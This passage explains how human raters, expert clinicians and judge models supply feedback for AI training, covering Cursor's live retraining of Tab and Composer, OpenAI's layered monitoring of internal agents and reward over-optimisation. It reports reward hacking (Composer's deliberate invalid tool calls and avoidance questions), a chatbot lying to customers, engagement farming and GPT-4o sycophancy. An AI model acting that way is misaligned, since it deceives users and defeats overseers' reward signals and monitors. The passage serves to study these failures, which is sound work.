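The rating scale also affects how closely an AI judge agrees with experts. In *RECITE* (2026), ten experts and a judge model, GPT-4o, assessed proposed entry criteria for clinical trials. On a scale from 0 to 4, the judge's agreement with the experts had a weighted kappa of 0.69, which counts near misses as partial agreement. With yes-or-no ratings, kappa was only 0.29, and that estimate was much less certain. Two people who give a borderline case a 2 and a 3 nearly agree, but they can give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question.

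Scores can be hard to compare across raters because one rater's 3 may be another's 4. Asking raters which of two answers is better avoids this problem, and it is the usual way to collect data for a reward model. Training then fits the reward model to these choices using the formula from the first section, known as the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the reward model currently scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.2. The formula predicts that people will choose A in 1 / (1 + e^(1.2 − 2.0)) = 69% of cases. For each recorded choice, training applies a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of that choice's predicted probability. The penalty is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize the total penalty. If ten people compare these two answers and seven choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(7/3), or about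 0.85.

A reward model trained only on comparisons uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict which one a rater will prefer. Adding five points to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so the model can learn that one dangerous answer is better than another without learning that both are unacceptable.

Random mistakes by raters shrink the gap between two answers' scores but keep their order. If careful raters would choose answer A nine times out of ten, the gap is 2.2. If one vote in five is then flipped at random, A wins only 74% of the votes and the gap falls to about 1.05. More comparisons can make up for this kind of noise, but not for a habit that raters share. If raters tend to pick the longer answer whatever its quality, the reward model learns to reward length, and more votes only reinforce this. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* lists this length bias among the known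 difficulties of RLHF.

### What a second opinion is worth

One remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several of them and take a majority vote. If each rater is independently right 70% of the time, the majority of three raters is right 78.4% of the time, because all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). With five raters, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Using five raters instead of one therefore takes five times the labour and cuts the error rate from 30% to about 16%.

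This calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent and that every case is equally hard, but real cases vary in difficulty. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on half of the outputs, while the other half are misleading enough that raters do no better than a coin toss. The average rater is still right 70% of the time, but a majority of five is right in only 74.6% of cases, and adding more raters can't raise that above 75%. Voting makes things worse when an error is so persuasive that most raters miss it. If only 40% of raters catch the error, a majority of five catches it just 32% of the time.

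An individual rater in Jain and colleagues' study was right 75.1% of the time on average, and sentences received an average of about five and a half ratings each. A majority vote of five independent raters with that accuracy would have been right about 90% of the time, but the actual majority was right 80.6% of the time. The tie-breaking rule may explain a little of the shortfall, but most of it probably comes from sentences that misled many raters at once, for example because they all found the same unreliable web page.

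Agreement between raters is a poor guide to whether they are right. Raters who share a misconception will give the same wrong answer wherever it applies. If two raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, they will agree on only 58% of them.

Who the raters are can matter more than how many there are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared two panels that had scored the same 1,600 summaries. A judge model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, so they were not scoring at random. They were apparently scoring something different from the experts, whose scores predicted the crowd's no better than the judge model's did. For a company that wanted the experts' opinion,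 hiring more crowdworkers would only have given a steadier measure of something else.

### Clinicians and sensitive conversations

Expert labels matter most when users can't judge the answer well. An extreme case is someone in the middle of a psychotic episode, who may well give a friendly reply to a chatbot that agrees with their delusion. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the version of 15 August.

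Over several months, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated responses, or advised OpenAI on its approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated how responses changed in live traffic and ran automated tests on hard cases.

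| | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Sample in the clinicians' comparison | 677 | 630 | 507 |
| Drop in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, according to clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated drop in live traffic compared with the August model | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
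| Acceptable responses in hard automated tests, August and October models | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

The top two rows are OpenAI's estimates of how common such conversations are, which the company says could change materially. For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The figure for severe symptoms covers only psychosis and mania.

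OpenAI's headline claim of a 65–80% reduction comes from the live-traffic estimates, not from the clinicians. The two sets of figures use different earlier models and different conversations, so they do not contradict each other. The tests deliberately use conversations likely to provoke a bad response, so a score of 27% does not mean the August model failed most distressed users.

Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was acceptable 71–77% of the time. If every response had one correct verdict and the clinicians made independent mistakes, these rates would mean each clinician was right about 82–87% of the time. But some of the disagreement must be about what a good response is, and more care would not remove that part.

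Errors in the ratings could also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose the true share of bad responses fell from 40% to 16%, a drop of 60%, and the clinicians misjudged 15% of the bad responses and 15% of the good ones. They would record a fall from 43% to 26%, a drop of only 39%. These rates are invented, since OpenAI published only the relative drops.

The October model came seven weeks after the August one, but a company could not repeat the clinicians' work for every release. OpenAI worked with its clinicians to build tests that it can run on new models before launch, and it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests. Later models then benefit from the clinicians' work too, as long as the tests still resemble what users bring to the model.

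### Why longer and more expert tasks slow judging down

Jain and colleagues' raters rated about 25 sentences an hour. At that rate, rating each of 1,000 sentences once takes 40 hours of work, which ten people could finish in half a day.

Professional work takes far longer to judge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and engineering, and had professionals compare AI models' work with that of a human expert without being told which was which. The work included spreadsheets, slide decks, legal documents and videos, and about two thirds of the tasks came with reference files that a reviewer might have to read. An expert needed 109 minutes on average to review a model's work on a task for the first time. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 pieces of work would take over 1,800 hours, or four and a half weeks for a team of ten working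 full time.

The difference has little to do with how fast the AI works. The professionals needed 404 minutes on average, while GPT-5 took roughly four and a half, about 90 times faster. Reviewing its work took more than twenty times as long as producing it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a review cost $86, based on the median wage in each occupation. The true cost is probably higher, because they recruited unusually experienced people.

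Finding reviewers also takes time. The project required at least four years in the occupation, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. It selected fewer than one applicant in ten to write tasks for the full set. A crowd-work site can supply hundreds of people who can look up a fact, but a company that needs experienced nurses or patent lawyers has far fewer candidates, and they usually have other jobs.

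Even these reviewers agreed with each other only 71% of the time. When other experts re-rated tasks that GPT-5 had lost to the human professional, they judged GPT-5's work better in 23% of their ratings. So a single expert's verdict can't settle a close case, and each extra opinion takes almost another two hours. Hiding which work came from an AI was also difficult, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name.

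### AI help for human raters

AI can speed up the search for errors while a person still makes the decision. An early example is OpenAI's CriticGPT, which pointed out problems in code written by other models. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that people preferred the AI's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors. The AI critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as "flawless", so they are also useful for checking labels.

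CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, so the people in that experiment contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms.

Jain and colleagues looked for help that would make people more accurate than the AI on the cases it was unsure about. They tested ten versions of a fact-checking assistant, each showing raters different information. When raters could see the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much and repeated its mistakes. Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked better, helping raters when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. People and the AI together reached 91.3% accuracy with this help and 89.3% without it, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

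As raters became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict made their judgements worse. A company that uses such an assistant would have to keep testing it on its own experienced raters, because results from newcomers may not apply to them.

Xu and colleagues then tried two other kinds of help on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. In one, raters saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model got right, where raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, an increase small enough to be chance.

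The other method split each question into smaller parts and gave people the parts that the model was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual searches. It made no difference to recognising deception, probably because the parts covered the topic of the conversation, not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Splitting up a task saves time only if one of the parts contains the error.

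Both studies recruited people from a general crowd-work site, and GPT-5-mini was a small model even when the second study appeared. Experts might catch more of the AI's mistakes. But stronger models make fewer mistakes, and those are probably harder to see.

### When a judge model can replace an expert

Judge models are fast and cheap enough to score every output, so companies want to know when they can do without human raters. The usual test compares how often the judge agrees with experts to how often the experts agree with each other. *InsightPro* (2026) applied this test to 72 research ideas scored by three experts, and *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) applied it to ten pairs of research reports, each judged by five people.

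| Study | Work judged | Judge model | Measure | Judge and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work | Specially trained grader | Same choice | 66% | 71% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Research reports | GPT-5.5 | Same choice | 68% | 58% |
| *InsightPro* | Research ideas | GPT-6 Astra | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| *RECITE* | Clinical-trial criteria | GPT-4o | Weighted kappa | 0.69 | 0.53–0.82 |

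The measures differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row. In each row, the judge's agreement with the experts is close to or higher than the experts' agreement with each other. *InsightPro* also found that stronger models made better judges, with the correlation rising from 0.43 for the weakest model.

Noise alone can explain why a judge agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other. If each expert is right 70% of the time, two of them agree in 58% of cases, while a judge that is right 95% of the time agrees with one of them in 68%. The research reports had these same agreement rates, but with only ten pairs, the judge's true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

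Raw agreement can also be misleading. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), experts' median score for fluency was the maximum for 86% of summaries. A program that always gave full marks would have agreed with them 86% of the time without identifying any badly written summaries. Two judge models matched the experts' exact score on only 13% and 25% of summaries, but their more precise scores tended to be lower for summaries that experts rated lower.

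Asking experts whether they accept an AI judge's verdict also gives weak evidence. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two experts accepted the judge's score in 74% and 71% of cases. They might have agreed less often if they had scored the answers first, since Jain and colleagues found that people who see an AI's verdict tend to follow it.

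A more serious problem for an improvement loop is that AI judges can do worse on AI-written answers, which are the ones a company needs to judge. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether a judge model could replace a human reviewer of legal answers under German law. Measured against an expert, GPT-5.4-mini passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by language models. The correlation between human and AI scores for whether the legal result was correct fell from 0.76 on human-written answers to 0.62 on AI-written ones. A company that has checked a judge only on human work may therefore overestimate its reliability on AI-written answers.

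*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists other known faults in AI judges. The order of two answers can sway a judge's choice, though scoring each answer separately avoids this. Judges also favour their own writing or text that seems familiar to them. A panel of small judges from different model families can do better than one large judge, presumably because their mistakes overlap less. Judges can also fail to notice that an error has been repaired, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found.

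Judge models can reasonably replace experts on the kinds of work where someone has recently compared the two, but using them elsewhere is risky. Those comparisons need new expert labels whenever the outputs being judged change much, so judge models reduce the slow human work without eliminating it.

### Passing a few long agent runs to people

An AI agent can work for hours, take thousands of actions and leave a record so long that people are unlikely to read all of it. A person who checks only the final result can miss what the agent did along the way. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave some of its staff a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not covered. Its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures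 and added monitoring of whole runs before letting a limited group use the model again.

To monitor its internal agents at scale, OpenAI relies on AI to decide what people should see. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of this system. First, probes look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. Then a model reviews the agent's work, an AI agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows. Human responders come last and can intervene before an incident gets worse.

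An earlier version of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal coding agents used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the agents' actions and reasoning after each session. In five months, it checked tens of millions of agent runs and passed about 1,000 of them to human reviewers (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). People would have needed about 167,000 hours to read even ten million runs at one minute each.

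The people at the end see only the problems that every earlier layer passes on. If each of the four automated layers passed on only 90% of the real problems it received, 66% would reach a person. If the layers miss the same problems, fewer are lost in total, but the lost ones are all of one type and nobody learns of them. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. This is more likely when both come from the same company.

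OpenAI tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. Recorded incidents can only show whether the monitors would catch problems that someone has already found. The audits can find new problems if the people or models doing them also check runs that no monitor flagged.

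## Retraining a live coding assistant several times a day

Every rater or judge model adds a step between a mistake and its correction. The code editor Cursor has shortened this process for two of its AI models, Tab and Composer, by training them directly on what programmers do with their output. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests. A newly trained checkpoint of either model can reach users within hours.

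### The rule hidden in Tab's rewards

Cursor Tab makes a prediction whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If it shows the prediction as a suggestion, the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it or keep typing to ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. They wanted it to make fewer distracting suggestions. This takes more than a smarter model, because sometimes the code gives no clue to what the programmer will do next, and then it is better to show nothing.

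One solution is a separate filter. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used a small statistical model with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the model's score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jackson and colleagues instead changed Tab itself so that it would make fewer bad suggestions.

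They did this with rewards. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive average reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. This threshold is a product decision, and here the reward for one accepted suggestion offsets the penalty for three rejected ones. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another part of the code and suggest more edits there.

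### The policy gradient and the need for fresh data

The rewards define what Tab should do, but training still has to work out how to change the weights. Cursor uses a *policy gradient*, a method that makes actions more likely when they earn a high reward and less likely when they earn a low one. In symbols,

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s) ].

Here θ is the model's weights and J(θ) is its average reward. The situation s is the state of the code, and the action a is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion. The model chooses action a in situation s with probability π(a | s) and receives the reward R(s, a). The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. Training multiplies this change by the reward and averages the result over many actions (the E in the formula).

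Suppose a model shows a certain kind of suggestion half the time, programmers accept 10% of those suggestions, and a single parameter sets the probability of showing one through a logistic function. Each time the model shows the suggestion, the ∇ log π term is 0.5. An acceptance contributes 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and a rejection −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125, which averages −0.075 per suggestion shown. The half of cases with no suggestion contribute nothing, so the overall gradient is −0.0375. Because the gradient is negative, training will make the model show this kind of suggestion less often.

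The average in the formula must be taken over actions chosen by the current model. Suppose several updates have reduced the share of cases where the model shows the suggestion from 50% to 20%. The correct gradient is now 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.15) = −0.024. In the old data, the suggestion still appears half the time, so reusing that data gives 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.15) = −0.06, which makes the push against the suggestion 2.5 times too strong.

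Engineers can correct for this by giving each old example a weight equal to its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. This works less well as the two models become more different. If the new model often makes a suggestion that the old one rarely made, the few reactions to it get large weights. If the old model never made the suggestion, there are no reactions to reweight.

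Cursor releases each new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions to it before the next training step. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting this on-policy data took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson and colleagues described the system. If traffic were even throughout the day, Tab would handle 25 to 33 million requests in that time, although many would end with no suggestion.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. The improvement was almost entirely in the suggestions they no longer had to ignore. For example, if the old acceptance rate was 30%, 1,000 suggestions would have brought 300 acceptances and 700 rejections. The new model would make 790 suggestions, with about 303 acceptances and 487 rejections. (Cursor did not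 publish the actual rate.)

The reward was designed to achieve that. But acceptance is a quick judgement, and a programmer may delete an accepted line a minute later. The comparison is also between two complete models, so other differences between them may have contributed to the result.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer takes on larger jobs than Tab: it reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the code, and a session can take dozens of steps. Most of its training happens before users see it. Cursor built the version described in the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights. It trained the model further on code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions that closely copied real ones.

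A simulation can copy a computer quite faithfully, but the person directing the agent is much harder to copy. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, therefore add a round of training on real use. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, usually within an hour of an edit. One cycle draws on billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).
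2. Cursor's software converts those responses into rewards.
3. Training calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and makes the change.
4. The new checkpoint goes through automatic tests, to check that it is not significantly worse than the last one.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it to people who use Auto, the setting that chooses a model for them.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five checkpoints a day. Cursor has not published how long each step takes, so the slowest step is unknown.

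Cursor runs these steps one after another to keep the data on-policy. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, that this leaves the company's processors idle for long periods.

In simulated training, by contrast, Cursor runs the sessions and the weight updates at the same time. A session may therefore begin with slightly outdated weights, though it can switch to newer ones partway through. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides some of the infrastructure, estimates that the outdated data reduces learning efficiency by a few percent, while alternating between sessions and updates would leave about half the computing capacity idle. New weights are ready every 5 to 15 minutes. To get them to data centres around the world quickly, the system sends only what has changed, which can be a twentieth of the full terabyte.

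Real use also gives a noisier signal than simulation. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.75, so training can treat each success as 0.25 above average and each failure as 0.75 below. A real user makes a request once, so if the attempt fails, it is hard to tell whether the attempt was poor or the task was hard. Training therefore needs large batches to average out this noise.

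### Testing a checkpoint before and after release

The automatic tests include CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' work. Naman Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that a tool traces finished code back to the request that produced it, giving the team a realistic request and a solution that an engineer kept. In one task, an engineer complains that a job reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded. The agent has to trace the problem to a fault in the tool that builds the program, despite unrelated, misleading warnings in the logs.

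The reference solutions in CursorBench change a median of 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. Its requests are shorter, with a median of 390 characters compared with 1,185 to 3,055. Shorter requests leave more for the agent to work out, as everyday requests do. But the tasks come from engineers at one company, whose code and habits may differ from those of Cursor's customers.

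Cursor also runs controlled experiments on live traffic. Naman Jain says these catch versions whose work passes an automatic grader but feels worse to the developer using it. One drawback of live testing is that some users encounter these problems before Cursor can find them.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, real-time training made the agent's edits remain in the code 2.28% more often, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages from users by 3.13%, and shortened the wait for a response by 10.3%.

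Random assignment makes it unlikely that the differences come from who was using Composer, but the differences are small. If 80% of edits had survived before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that to about 82%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error, which all matter for effects this small.

They also do not say how many updates produced the gains. If the 2.28% gain took a week, or about 33 five-hour cycles, each update would have added about 0.07% on average, far too little for a user to notice. Frequent releases therefore do not mean that Composer gets noticeably better several times a day.

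The drop in waiting time is the largest of the three effects and the easiest to interpret. Cursor rewards speed directly in at least some of its training. For Composer 2, the successor to the version in this test, simulated training subtracts a penalty from the reward:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)).

Here x combines the amount of text and the number of tool calls and turns in a session, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, and the 7 units from 8 to 15 also add 2. The penalty therefore discourages wasted steps most strongly on easy tasks and lets the model work longer on hard ones.

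The other two measures are weaker evidence of code quality. An edit may survive because it is correct or because nobody has found the bug yet. The share of edits that survive can also rise because the model avoids difficult edits, which Composer learned to do at one point.

### Two cases of reward hacking

Composer needs to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor's training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

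Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Tab also earns 0 when it shows nothing, but Cursor wants Tab to hold back when its chances are poor, whereas Composer's users had asked for work to be done. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, making an honest attempt the better choice. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered the problem.

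In the second case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor could not penalise all questions, because asking is right when a request is ambiguous. But the reward had no point at which more questions stopped improving Composer's score, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. The team noticed this while monitoring Composer's behaviour and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised.

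A model that asks a question instead of attempting hard requests can score better on the measures in the A/B test. Suppose 60 of 100 requests are easy and 40 are hard, and users keep 90% of the easy edits and half of the hard ones. If the model attempts everything, users keep 74 of its 100 edits. If it attempts only the easy requests, they keep 54 of 60, so the survival rate rises from 74% to 90% while the amount of useful work falls. Keeta's experimental support model, which handed customers to a human straight away, had a similar fault.

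Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users who want to get something done will object. The argument is convincing only for faults that users notice in time to affect the reward. Even the unnecessary questions, which users could easily see, were found by monitoring the editing rate.

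Simulated training has produced odd behaviour too. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the model sometimes began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to ignore every tool except the terminal. The team monitored training for such habits and added rewards to discourage them. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there to get a better reward. Training on real use avoids this problem because there is no simulation to recognise.

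### Why coding suits a fast loop

Coding assistants have several advantages for rapid retraining. They handle enough requests to fill a large batch in hours, and programmers react quickly, within seconds for Tab and usually within an hour for Composer. Automatic tests can check much of the work before release. Mistakes are often easy to undo, because programmers can review an edit and return to an earlier version of their code.

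Cassano points out that a model has to be good before live training begins, because users will abandon a bad one and stop giving feedback. Experiments are also riskier with real users than in a simulation, because a strange attempt wastes a customer's time rather than just computing time.

*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from RLinf, a project that makes reinforcement-learning software, calls Tab the first successful use of online reinforcement learning to improve a live service. That claim may be too strong, because Meta was already retraining its character chatbots on user traffic in 2024. Tab's short retraining cycle is more unusual, since Meta and Keeta took weeks between versions.

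Many companies could not copy Cursor's method directly, because they have no clear equivalent of an accepted edit. At Microsoft Research, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative that needs no numerical reward, described in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*. A model plays a simple text game without being told the rules and writes notes on what it learned from the game's responses. The model is then trained to act as if it had the notes in front of it, and it plays again. Its success rate rose over successive rounds, and in one of the two games tested, its answers shrank to about 70% of their original length by the third round.

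Dong and colleagues also found it critical that the notes came from the same model they were training. This supports Cursor's emphasis on using on-policy data, even though the two training methods are quite different. However, Dong and colleagues tested their method on small puzzles with clear rules, which are much simpler than a customer's codebase.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Cursor has since used its data in a slower loop as well. Itworked with SpaceXAI, the AI unit of SpaceX, to train the model Grok 4.5 using trillions of tokens of data from developers working with agents. A new model can learn how programmers work from recorded use, but this loop can't correct a mistake made today until the next large training run.

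Cursor described its Tab and Composer loops before SpaceX bought the company, so the current product may work differently. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* puts the 2026 purchase at $60 billion, and the product is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Sharing data with a larger company also raises questions about permission. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an internal investigation that began while SpaceX was still buying Cursor.

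The five-hour cycle will also become harder to maintain as agents take on longer tasks. Composer 2.5 took an average of 6.7 minutes per task in one set of coding tests, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so most sessions finish well before the next checkpoint is due. But if an agent works for six hours before the user looks at the result, a five-hour cycle ends before any feedback arrives. Cursor would then have to use each checkpoint for longer or train on feedback about older ones. Cassano expects the release interval to lengthen for this reason, although the team was still trying to shorten it when he was interviewed.

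Longer tasks also produce fewer user reactions. Six hours of ten-minute tasks can give 36 reactions, while one six-hour task gives only one. That reaction may be more reliable, because the user is judging finished work instead of one edit. But it does not show which of the agent's hundreds of actions helped or hurt, a difficulty known as the *credit assignment* problem. If a wrong assumption early on ruins an otherwise careful job, a single low reward counts against the careful steps too. Training then needs many more examples to distinguish the mistake from the careful steps.

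## When training on approval makes a system worse

A customer asks a shopping chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three in stock has it. The chatbot can admit this and risk a poor rating, or claim that two of them have it and probably get a good one. *Approval* is how people rate an answer when they receive it. *Benefit* is how much the answer helps them, which this customer will discover only after the purchase. Most feedback that companies can collect quickly measures approval.

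Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated such a shop. A small chatbot advised customers played by a larger language model, and was trained on the ratings those customers gave straight after the conversation. Liang and colleagues also scored each outcome. Buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when an $800 option would have done scored 0.8. During training, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while the average score fell below zero, which is worse than if they had bought nothing. In one test, the trained chatbot told the lie about 8K televisions described above.

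### Why more training first helps and then hurts

Training on approval can make a system worse because the reward model predicts approval imperfectly and because approval is only a rough measure of benefit. Researchers have measured the first problem more precisely because they can study it without human raters.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its scores as the truth. They used 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model to train and check smaller reward models, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold model's score rose and then fell. Researchers call this decline *over-optimisation*.

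The simplest way to optimise is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest reward. A larger n moves the chosen answers further from what the model would normally write. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, Gao and colleagues found that the true score follows

R = d(α − βd).

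The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 10 answers gains 0.83 points. The gain peaks at 1.0 with about 148 answers and drops to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the result at 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the score also rose and then fell, following R = d(α − β ln d).

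For the true score to fall, the reward model must make mistakes other than ordinary random error, such as badly overrating a few unusual answers. A harder search finds more of these answers. With only well-behaved random error, a higher score would still mean a better answer on average. For example, if a score is half true quality and half such noise, an answer that scores two points above average is on average one point better.

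Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the true score and reduced over-optimisation. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, had about the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

Later work has extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of data can support. The achievable gain grows roughly as

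√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a gold model of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible gain by only about 11%. Training harder without more data eventually adds nothing, and may do harm.

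All of these experiments used another model's judgments as the ground truth. They therefore cover only errors in predicting approval, not cases where people approve of wrong answers.

### More hearts, less help

Meta ran a live experiment in which a model predicted user approval well, but approval was the wrong target. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a message, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests.

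They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

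The true size of the 9.7% gain could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%, but the 28% gain is clearly real. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and it answered one user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every message. This version would have won an A/B test that counted only hearts.

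### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback and memory, and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs reward.

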